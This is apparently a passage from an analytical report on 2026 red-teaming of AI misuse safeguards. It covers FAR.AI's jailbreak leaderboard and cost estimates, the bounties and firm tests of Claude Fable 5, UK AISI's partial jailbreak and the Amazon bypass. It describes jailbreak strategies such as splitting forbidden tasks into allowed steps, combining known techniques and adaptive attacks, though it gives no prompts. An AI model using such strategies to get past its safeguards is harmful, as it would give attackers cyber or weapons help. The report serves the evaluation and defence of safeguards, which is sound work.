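The Trajectory Labs result depends heavily on who interprets it. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had stayed within its policy. In one case the model had found and patched a flaw, which the policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had divided a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed. Four of these ten ended in a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects less capable models could have done about as well unaided, but reports no test of this.

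Anthropic's interpretation is defensible, since a classifier can only enforce the policy it has. But the result also suggests that the policy has a gap. OpenAI's threat model explicitly includes this kind of misuse, in which a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful workflow. OpenAI might have given the same 11 reports more weight.

Under OpenAI's criteria, a jailbreak first had to unlock behaviour that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability survived the jailbreak, using ExploitBench for cyber jailbreaks. This is sensible, but a finding of "no jailbreaks that met these criteria" may exclude some that worked but seemed too weak to matter.

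The four firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but OpenAI doesn't mention giving them the chain of thought. Differences in access to it and in computing power may explain why the internal team found new jailbreaks and the firms found none that qualified. The results are hard to compare, though, because OpenAI doesn't state whether the internal team's jailbreaks would have met the same criteria, or whether the firms attacked a version that already included the fixes.

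SecureBio's figures are averages, which limits what they can show. Astra's safeguards refused a larger share of the requests they should have refused than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which refused 66.2%. But Astra's also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, so some of the improvement may have come from greater strictness. When testing the earlier model, SecureBio had also noted that answers that aren't refusals can vary greatly in risk.

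A hired firm depends on the developer for access, payment and perhaps its next contract. OpenAI describes long relationships in which testers learn its policies and safeguards and refine their methods with each launch. This surely makes them better attackers, but it also gives them a reason not to embarrass the client. The public usually reads the client's summary of their work.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

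In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of leading developers' misuse safeguards. No developer had commissioned it. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, introduces the comparison as the first systematic head-to-head test of the safeguards these developers ship.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against each model, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

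The tests had three stages, because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. The first stage used eight requests per area. Combinations that worked on at least half of them went on to 24 new ones, and those that worked on half of those went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it cleared FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on the full set in at least one area.

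| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Headline price of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

The expert did not tailor the combinations to a particular model, but more than three quarters of them were universal on Grok, compared with about one in sixteen of the random ones. Random and expert attacks still succeeded in much the same areas. Their success rates across the five areas on Grok and Gemini had a rank correlation of 0.93, so a developer can use an inexpensive random search to find where an expert is likely to succeed.

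A developer that published only an average success rate could report a very low number even if its model had several universal jailbreaks. In Gemini's case, 18 attacks that worked every time would add only 1.8 percentage points to the average across the 1,000 random combinations.

The gap between the models matters because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok next. Strong safeguards on one model do little to prevent harm if a similarly capable model will help. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard that would require models to resist common attacks, using defences that other developers already run. Failing would show that a model is vulnerable to methods its competitors can already stop, though a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

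Later models do not always improve in every area. None of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced against Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as weak as its predecessor or weaker in the other four areas.

### How FAR.AI calculates the price

FAR.AI uses two prices, which can differ a lot for the same model. The $58 for Grok is the total amount the researchers spent attacking the model with random combinations, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63, which implies total spending of around $3,700. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 might be slight variations on a single idea.

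The second price is an estimate for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal. Timm and colleagues assume that this attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. They chose 103 because it keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a jailbreak at the 75% threshold to 5%, and gives an 80% chance of recognising one that really works 85% of the time. The price is then roughly:

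price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × a correction for near-duplicates

Suppose an attempt costs five cents and one combination in ten passes the first screen. The attacker makes eight attempts on every combination and another 95 on those that pass, for an average of 17.5 attempts per combination. If one combination in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 attempts to find one, which cost roughly $44. This estimate must be corrected upward if the successful combinations resemble one another. Ten versions of the same weakness are harder to find than ten unrelated weaknesses, because an attacker who misses the idea they share misses all ten.

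On this second measure, a universal jailbreak of Grok costs $102 to $206 in four of the five areas, and one of Gemini costs $307 to $581. The $206 figure is for jailbreaking Grok for cyber attacks, for which FAR.AI's announcement gives an average of $24. An attacker who skipped the first screen and tested every combination in full would pay several times more, up to $6,200 to jailbreak Gemini for cyber attacks.

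The formula breaks down if no combination succeeded, because it would divide by zero. The researchers then use a standard statistical rule that if a search finds nothing, one can be 95% confident that the expected number of finds was below about three. They replace the zero with three, which gives the figure of $14,200. They interpret this as the least an attacker using their toolkit would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists.

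This figure depends more on the size of FAR.AI's search than on the individual model. Under the published formula, running twice as many unsuccessful combinations would roughly double it. It is also the same wherever the search found nothing, so Grok and Fable 5 both get "over $14,200" in biology.

The headline comparison therefore pairs an average ($58) with a statistical bound from a different calculation (more than $14,000). On the second measure, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is still very large, at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in cyber. The ranking also held when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate, so it is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

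### Limits of the comparison

The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them across so many combinations would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. UK AISI used software of this kind to break the strongest classifiers in February 2026. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show resistance to common, ready-made attacks, and are consistent with specialists finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours.

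The tests also covered only direct exchanges with a chatbot, not agents that use tools over long tasks. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. An automated grader checked that each answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful detail, but an answer could pass and still contain a mistake that would ruin the work. This is a serious reason not to treat $58 as the price of usable help with a weapon. It matters less for the ranking, because such errors would have to be extremely common in Grok's and Gemini's answers to close the gap. The researchers also cite recent work suggesting that jailbreaks reduce the abilities of more capable models less.

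The grader can also miss responses where a jailbreak succeeded. FAR.AI's own red-teamers checked 600 responses and found that it had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the answers from a jailbreak that worked on every biology request, that jailbreak would score only about 67%, below the three-quarters threshold. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, since the grader did recognise ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. But the misses are a reason to be cautious about the finding that none of the four models had a universal biology jailbreak in the tests behind the price estimates.

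Conditions differed slightly among the four models. The researchers capped Gemini's answers at a shorter length, which they found made almost no difference. They ran the first stage for the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium reasoning setting. This generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so it probably didn't help them.

FAR.AI's announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area tested. But in its technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and most of those found by random search worked in only one.

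FAR.AI also has ties to the industry. It red-teams for leading AI companies, and Anthropic has thanked it for attacking earlier versions of its classifiers. Anthropic may therefore have had more practice defending against the kinds of attack FAR.AI uses. That would be a legitimate way to become more secure, but it could make Fable 5 look slightly better on this test than it would on one by unfamiliar testers.

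### Testers without a contract

Before publishing, FAR.AI gave frontier developers an unredacted version of the report so that they could correct errors in it and improve their safeguards. Many other researchers have no such way to share their findings with developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. They want AI companies to adopt something like the disclosure system developed in computer security decades ago.

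Gleave runs an organisation that would benefit from such a system, but the complaint is reasonable. A researcher who finds a cyber jailbreak while a developer is paying only for biology jailbreaks may have to choose between writing to an ordinary support address, posting publicly and saying nothing.

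## Claude Fable 5: one model searched by every arrangement

The testing of Claude Fable 5 is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of these arrangements for any model. Bounty participants, UK AISI, an internal team and hired firms tested its cyber safeguards before its launch on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic reported each group's results in the system card. Outsiders without a contract also tested them after the launch. Three days after launch, the US government restricted the model because of one outside report, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone for almost three weeks.

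The card's robustness section covers only hacking, so it is not evidence for claims about biology. Fable 5 had separate classifiers for biology that Anthropic loosened in August.

### The tasks and the results

Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks and used them for most of this testing. Testers had to get the model to exploit software flaws, build ransomware or self-spreading worms, or break into a target system. Anthropic designed the tasks so that models as capable as its older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. If a tester failed, it was therefore probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

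This is a sensible way to test safeguards, but it means a successful jailbreak might give an attacker nothing new. Fable 5 is dangerous mainly because it can do things older models can't. Anthropic tested how well several models without safeguards could write exploits for known flaws in Firefox. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

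The card describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. In it, Anthropic also predicted that the classifiers would hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. Unusually, outsiders can check this prediction.

| Tester | System and access | Effort | Task | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Single hacking questions, then long tasks | Answers to questions; reliable completion of long tasks | Jailbreak for single questions; some steps of long tasks |
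| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards; no API access or rewinding | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Anthropic's attack tasks | Task completed, with Claude doing the key intellectual work | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5; vetted participants, same limits | 2,000 submissions | Anthropic's attack tasks | As in the public bounty | No jailbreak |
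| Internal automated attacker | Fable 5; up to 400 turns, with rewinding | Total not stated | Short, mostly simple attack tasks | Task completed | 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | Anthropic's attack tasks | Task completed; same method works on others | A browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
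| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Creating ransomware | Task completed | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Anthropic's attack tasks | Task completed | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreak techniques | Single hacking requests | Model complies | None worked |

### A thousand hours against a different model

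Gray Swan ran the bounty with Anthropic in two parts. Vetted participants attacked Fable 5 in the private part. The public part was much larger, and participants attacked Opus 4.8 running with the same classifier and a similar probe. The card attributes the 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours to the public part.

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing, but didn't mention at that point that participants had spent this time on another model. The statement is accurate because it refers to the classifiers, but many readers will have taken it as a result for Fable 5. Anthropic also gave the number of hours less firmly in the card, where it "believes" that the attempts correspond to "on the order of" 1,000 hours.

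Anthropic concedes that the two systems are similar but not identical, and how much the substitution matters depends on where a weakness lies. Both models use the same classifier, so participants could find its faults on either one. They could not find faults specific to Fable 5's probe, which Anthropic trained on the same data as Opus 4.8's but which reads Fable 5's activations. Fable 5 might also be able to interpret a heavily disguised request that Opus 4.8 could not.

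The private bounty provides better evidence about Fable 5, but much less of it. Participants in the public part made about 100 attempts an hour. At that rate, 2,000 private submissions would take 20 hours. Each private submission may well have taken longer to prepare, but the card doesn't give the hours spent. Anthropic attributes the low volume to its verification requirements and the programme's short duration.

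It also began paying participants in the private bounty by the hour to keep them engaged, because the task was so difficult. The difficulty is a good sign for the safeguards, but it also means that the null result may partly reflect participants giving up.

Participants in both parts had some freedoms that bounties don't usually allow. They could write the model's standing instructions, add tools and use other AI models for help, provided that Claude did the key intellectual work. But unlike a criminal with an ordinary developer account, they couldn't connect their own software to the model through its API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

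The two task-specific jailbreaks worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, and each needed reworking to suit its particular question.

### What rewinding and 400 turns add

The internal attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, had the abilities that bounty participants lacked. In each run, it tried to get Fable 5 to complete one short task, and it could break that task into smaller pieces.

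The attacker completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, with the older models using their own default safeguards. The drop from 57% to 5% is the best evidence in the card that Fable 5's safeguards improved on those of earlier models, because the attacker and the tasks stayed the same. Anthropic later disclosed that in the month before launch it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

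However, part of the drop probably comes from strictness. The launch post describes the tasks as mostly simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server. Such a request can be innocent, but Fable 5's wide safety margin may still catch it. A strict classifier does well on such a test even if it is no better at recognising disguised attacks.

Anthropic argues that because the tasks were simple, the remaining 5% doesn't indicate a significant weakness. That seems fair for the individual successes, but it is less clear what a stronger attacker would have achieved, since Opus 4.7 is considerably less capable than the model it was attacking.

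The 5% figure is a share of tasks, while two successes in 100,000 is a share of attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much rewinding helps. If the bounty had used 40 tasks, and its two jailbreaks had each solved a different one, participants would also have broken 5% of the tasks. The card doesn't give the number of tasks. Rewinding must help to some extent, because it lets an attacker learn from each block without losing earlier progress.

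### Where skill seems to matter

The clearest evidence that skill matters comes from comparing UK AISI with the unnamed partner. Both attacked the final launch version of the safeguards with single hacking requests. The partner tried harmful requests, both alone and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Within a few hours, UK AISI's red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws.

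The access and the type of task were similar, so most of the difference probably comes from the testers' methods. The partner used 30 techniques that were already public, which Anthropic had good reason to train against, while UK AISI's team developed an attack for this system. This explanation is uncertain because the card doesn't specify whether the institute could see the classifiers' scores, as it has in other tests, or how often its jailbreak worked.

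*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an independent study that also appeared in June, supports the same conclusion. It reports the automated tests of 7,826 harmful requests described earlier. On both models, attacks that adapted to the responses accounted for most of the remaining weakness, while fixed disguises hardly worked. A test that uses only fixed, known techniques will therefore make a model like these look safer than it is against a patient expert. Franco (2026) later extended the study to Fable 5.1.

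Trajectory Labs also got further than most. It found one strategy that made Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these didn't work on other tasks. It then spent about five more days on a published automated technique and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on longer tasks.

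Anthropic wrote in the launch post that on more complex and realistic tasks it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks "on our production system". This is true, because Trajectory Labs developed the Firefox exploit while attacking Opus 4.8. But the post doesn't mention that a hired firm had got a browser exploit past almost the same defences.

The other two named firms found less. SC Media describes the 10a Labs test as a 20-hour attempt to create ransomware using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. The attempt failed, but like the unnamed partner, the firm used established techniques, so its failure is weak evidence about new ones. ALICE found that the classifiers inconsistently handled requests on the border between defence and attack, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

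### Single questions and long tasks

UK AISI and Trajectory Labs also got some answers to single questions and found long tasks much harder. UK AISI spent about two more days extending its jailbreak to long tasks. The extended version sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps, but didn't reliably get it to complete a whole task.

Long tasks give the safeguards more chances to detect an attack. 10a Labs found that the classifiers responded not only to suspicious words but also to the overall pattern of an operation, once enough pieces had appeared together. Anthropic saw something similar when it ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench without trying to evade the safeguards. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. This suggests that a jailbreak may allow a fair amount of work before the classifiers stop it.

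The criterion is very important because an attacker who can get only single answers still has to plan the operation, run the code, interpret the errors and decide what to ask next. A novice would struggle with that, but an experienced hacker might find the answers useful. Long tasks are the right test if the aim is only to stop the model from carrying out attacks by itself. If the aim is also to deny expert advice to people who already know how to hack, then what UK AISI found in its first few hours is more serious than "no universal jailbreak" suggests.

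The institute asked readers not to use its times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models. Its testing window was short, and its team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The times therefore don't show that Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6, in which UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round.

The results are also weak evidence on Anthropic's prediction that the classifiers would withstand top experts for several days. UK AISI's reported work stopped after two days and a few hours, too soon to test the prediction much. Trajectory Labs' second attempt found no universal jailbreak in about five days, which supports the prediction slightly better, though it mainly tested one technique.

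The second half of Anthropic's stated goal is to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that the company can detect and stop the attacker before large-scale use. The card's robustness section doesn't test this. It describes how long attacks took and whether they worked, but not how many would have led Anthropic to close an ordinary user's account.

### The first public claim

Shortly after launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported getting useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The evidence was screenshots and what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt.

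Besides arguing that its classifiers run separately from the model's refusals, Anthropic said that some of the example outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

The first point is plausible because Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so someone can receive a fluent reply to an alarming question even though the classifiers worked. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 has answered instead, but a screenshot may not include the notice.

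Neither side published enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. Screenshots can show that a model produced some text, but not that the text was accurate or would help an attacker. Anthropic's review depends on records that only Anthropic can search. The evidence described by SecurityWeek covers a range of subjects but includes no fixed set of questions and no success rate, so it doesn't show that Pliny's jailbreak was universal. Anthropic later classed extracting the system prompt as out of scope for cyber jailbreaks and pointed out that it publishes its system prompts anyway.

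### The Amazon report and the export order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, produced the report that had consequences. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic confirmed that the bypass worked, which makes it the best-established failure of Fable 5's safeguards after launch.

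The dispute was about how much the technique mattered. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set the underlying model apart.

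If those tests are right, the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost nothing. The tests don't show whether the same technique could have gotten Fable 5 to do something other models can't, and Anthropic doesn't describe trying it on harder targets. "Routine defensive work" also seems a little generous. In the list of intended blocks it published after the model's return, Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk activity that the classifiers should stop. By that list, the classifiers should have blocked the demonstration code, even though it was probably harmless.

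On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

CyberScoop reported that the Amazon report had alarmed the Trump administration. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. On this account, the order didn't depend on anyone finding a universal jailbreak.

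### 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

Four days after the order, the bounty programme 0DIN published the results of running its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the first day. Eleven of them worked, compared with 91 from the same catalogue against Opus 4.8 and 130 against Opus 4.7. 0DIN called 11 a minimum because the suspension had cut its testing short.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these numbers because it buys jailbreaks from researchers and sells a scanning product, which the post advertises. The post doesn't list the forbidden requests it used, explain what counted as working, or give the size of the catalogue. It also doesn't mention checking whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 wrote each answer. This could matter a great deal, since 91 of the jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8, which answers many of Fable 5's blocked requests.

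The downward trend is more believable than the exact count, because it agrees with Anthropic's internal test and doesn't especially serve 0DIN's interests, but an interrupted run on Fable 5 may exaggerate the improvement. The post attributes the export order to Pliny's viral jailbreak, but Anthropic and CyberScoop both attribute it to the Amazon report, and Anthropic was dealing directly with the government.

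Nothing in 0DIN's count contradicts Anthropic's null result. Eleven techniques could each work on some requests without any of them unlocking most cyber tasks.

### The new classifier and the return to service

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

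The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which doesn't give the number of trials behind it. It applies to one technique, and UK AISI's doubts about OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 are a good reason to ask how well the classifier handles variations on that technique.

US CAISI tested the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither statement covers how long CAISI searched, what access it had, which tasks it used or whether it found any jailbreaks. Without those details, this favourable opinion from qualified people, reported by the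 company they were assessing, can't go into the table beside the other results.

It is also odd that the opinion covers the old safeguards. If Anthropic reports it correctly, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the version whose failure led to the controls. They may have judged the safeguards as a whole, while other officials were reacting to a single bypass.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme, which gives outside researchers at least one proper channel for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, the kind of finding that had caused the trouble. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new frontier models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to settle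 national security concerns in advance and avoid another delay.

Since September, Anthropic has let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, although that model is better at hacking than Fable 5. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained through a bypass in June would probably no longer require one.

### Whether later events overturned the null result

No public evidence has overturned the result under the system card's definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to unlock most or all cyber tasks. The Amazon technique worked, but the evidence shows it reached only a small part of what the safeguards cover. Pliny's screenshots and 0DIN's count don't establish that any jailbreak was universal. FAR.AI's July comparison also found no universal jailbreak, but it left out the adaptive attacks that seem to work best on this model.

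On 24 July, someone claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. If true, the claim would contradict the null result. Withholding a dangerous method is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from testing the claim. Anthropic or a government tester could settle the question by running the method on a fixed set of tasks and publishing only the score. Until somebody does that, the claim is little more than a reason to keep looking.

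The result looks weaker under a definition based on answering questions, like those used in the biology bounties and by FAR.AI. UK AISI had a jailbreak for single hacking questions before launch. If it worked on more than three quarters of a fair sample of questions, it would have met FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak in cyber. The institute didn't publish a success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

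Anthropic's claim also became broader over those three weeks. In the launch post, it wrote that outside organisations had failed to find universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and it acknowledged that UK AISI had made progress towards one. On 30 June, it wrote that no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 had been found, without limiting this to long tasks, but added that experts were still searching. The public had been able to use the model for only about three days of that period, so the later claim had less new evidence behind it than one would assume from the dates.

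UK AISI does not appear to have publicly reported whether it completed its jailbreak. At launch it was still modifying the attack and thought the changes might make it work on long tasks. The export order may have interrupted this work, since it barred foreign nationals outside the United States, who presumably make up most of the institute's staff. Neither Anthropic nor the institute has said publicly whether the testers kept their access during the suspension. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with updated safeguards, so completing the attack on Fable 5 would not show whether it works on the newer model.

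## What a search that finds nothing shows

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Basic probability gives a first estimate, which shows that 1,000 hours of searching rules out less than one might expect.

### From zero finds to a bound

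Suppose a group of attackers finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour and searches for T hours. Divide the search into very short intervals, each h hours long. The chance of a find in any one interval is about rh, so the chance of getting through all T/h intervals without one is (1 − rh) multiplied by itself T/h times. As the intervals shrink, this approaches a simple formula:

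P(no finds in T hours) = exp(−rT)

Here exp(−rT) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT. If the attackers average one find every 500 hours, a 1,000-hour search has rT = 2 and finds nothing 14% of the time.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound on r at the rate at which a search this long would find nothing only 5% of the time. That happens when rT is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/T. For 1,000 hours, this is one find every 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic might still have got its result even if similar attackers could break the system that often.

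If a search finds something, there is also a lower bound. The table applies the same reasoning to several searches.

| Search | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Rates consistent with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | 4,720 (central estimate) | None | At most one per 1,600 hours |
| Anthropic's open challenge | 3,700 | One | One per 660 hours to one per 146,000 |
| Bounty on the final classifier with a probe | 1,736 | None | At most one per 580 hours |
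| Public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards | About 1,000 | None | At most one per 333 hours |
| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | About 74 | None | At most one per 25 hours |

The range for the open challenge is very wide because it rests on a single find, and it overlaps with the range for the first bounty. If both systems had been equally hard to break, at one find per 3,700 hours, the first bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding nothing. The different outcomes are therefore weak evidence that one system was stronger, and the differences in the rules weaken it further.

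The same calculation works for people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants in the first bounty, and none found a universal jailbreak. If a share p of similar people could find one, the chance that all 183 would fail is (1 − p)¹⁸³. That chance is 5% when p is 1.6%, so up to 160 of every 10,000 similar people might succeed with similar effort, about 26 hours each on average.

Hours are a better measure than the number of people if attackers fail mostly because they need more time. But if most of them will never have the right idea, extra hours from the same 183 people add little, and only new people can lower the 1.6% figure.

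### What an hour is worth

The bound of one find per 333 hours applies to hours like those in the search, so it can't be applied directly to an expert with better access. Suppose experts would need seven hours on average to break a system, roughly what UK AISI's expert needed for the stronger of the two systems the institute compared. Suppose also that an hour of bounty work is worth a hundredth of an expert-hour. A 1,000-hour bounty then amounts to ten expert-hours, and its chance of missing the jailbreak is exp(−10/7), or 24%.

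The result depends heavily on the exchange rate:

| Value of one bounty hour | 1,000 bounty hours are worth | Chance of missing a seven-hour jailbreak | Shortest average expert time consistent with a null result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an expert-hour | 100 expert-hours | Less than one in a million | 33 hours |
| A hundredth | 10 expert-hours | 24% | 3.3 hours |
| A thousandth | 1 expert-hour | 87% | 20 minutes |

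So the same null result could mean that an expert would need most of a working week, or less than half an hour. No developer appears to have published an estimate of how bounty participants' time compares with experts' time. A developer could estimate this by having both groups attack the same older system under their usual conditions and comparing how long they take.

A hundredfold difference is plausible. In the earlier example with two layers of safeguards, testing the layers separately cut the number of tries about fiftyfold. If an expert with that access is also twice as productive as the average bounty participant, one hour of the expert's work is worth about a hundred bounty hours. The advantage from access may be smaller in practice, but the gap in skill could easily be larger than twofold.

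The total hours spent searching also don't reflect differences between participants. Suppose one person in a hundred has the background to break a particular system. A bounty with 183 randomly chosen participants would include no such person 16% of the time. At one in 500, the figure would be 69%, and the programme could run for a year without revealing much about what such a person would do.

### When the rate is not constant

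The formula assumes that every hour of searching is equally likely to produce a find and that the hours are independent, but neither assumption holds in real searches.

Participants who work separately tend to start with the same well-known tricks. If they try every idea ten times, 1,000 hours of work include only 100 hours of new searching, and the bound weakens from one find per 333 hours to one per 33. A developer can reduce the duplication by telling participants what others have tried, but this reveals useful information about the safeguards and may lead everyone to try similar ideas.

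Some attacks also take several steps, each building on the last, and short searches for them are less informative than the formula suggests. For example, two jailbreaks might each take 1,000 hours to find on average, but one depends on a single lucky idea and the other needs two discoveries in sequence, each averaging 500 hours. After 200 hours, the chance of having found nothing is 82% for the first jailbreak and 94% for the second. An attacker who has already made the first of the two discoveries needs only another 500 hours on average, but is still counted as having found no jailbreak. UK AISI may have been in this position with its partial jailbreak of Fable 5 when the first results were published.

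Stopping early doesn't harm the calculation if people stop for unrelated reasons, such as the end of a holiday. But if the most skilled attackers are the first to decide that the prize isn't worth the effort, the later hours come mostly from weaker ones, which distorts the result. The timing of an announcement can also mislead. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreak so far" on launch day will often be right simply because little time has passed.

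The system may also change during the test. If a developer modifies its safeguards after 700 of 1,000 hours, only the last 300 hours tested the final version, and those hours alone give a bound of one find per 100 hours. Discarding the earlier hours is usually too harsh, since most changes are meant to block more attacks. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They concluded that the only way to gain confidence in a repair from testing is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing a failure.

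### Predicting the next 10,000 hours

An upper bound on the rate doesn't directly give the chance that a system will survive future attacks. Calculating that chance requires a prior, meaning a view of how plausible each rate was before the search. The simplest prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After T hours without a find, each rate r then gets a weight proportional to exp(−rT), the probability of finding nothing in that time if r is the true rate. Scaling the weights to add up to one gives T × exp(−rT).

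The chance of surviving t further hours at a given rate is exp(−rt). Averaging this over all rates with the new weights gives:

P(no finds in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours of searching that finds nothing, the chance of finding nothing in another 1,000 hours is therefore 50%, and the chance of finding nothing in another 10,000 is 1,000/11,000, or 9%. A hundred people working 100 hours each would supply those 10,000 hours, and a hundred people is not many for a popular model.

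Littlewood and Strigini, specialists in software reliability, derived this formula for programs that had run without failing. They admitted that the prior behind it is rather unrealistic. The prior is pessimistic because it treats a find every minute and a find every year as equally plausible. A common alternative gives more weight to low rates and raises the figure from 9% to 30%.

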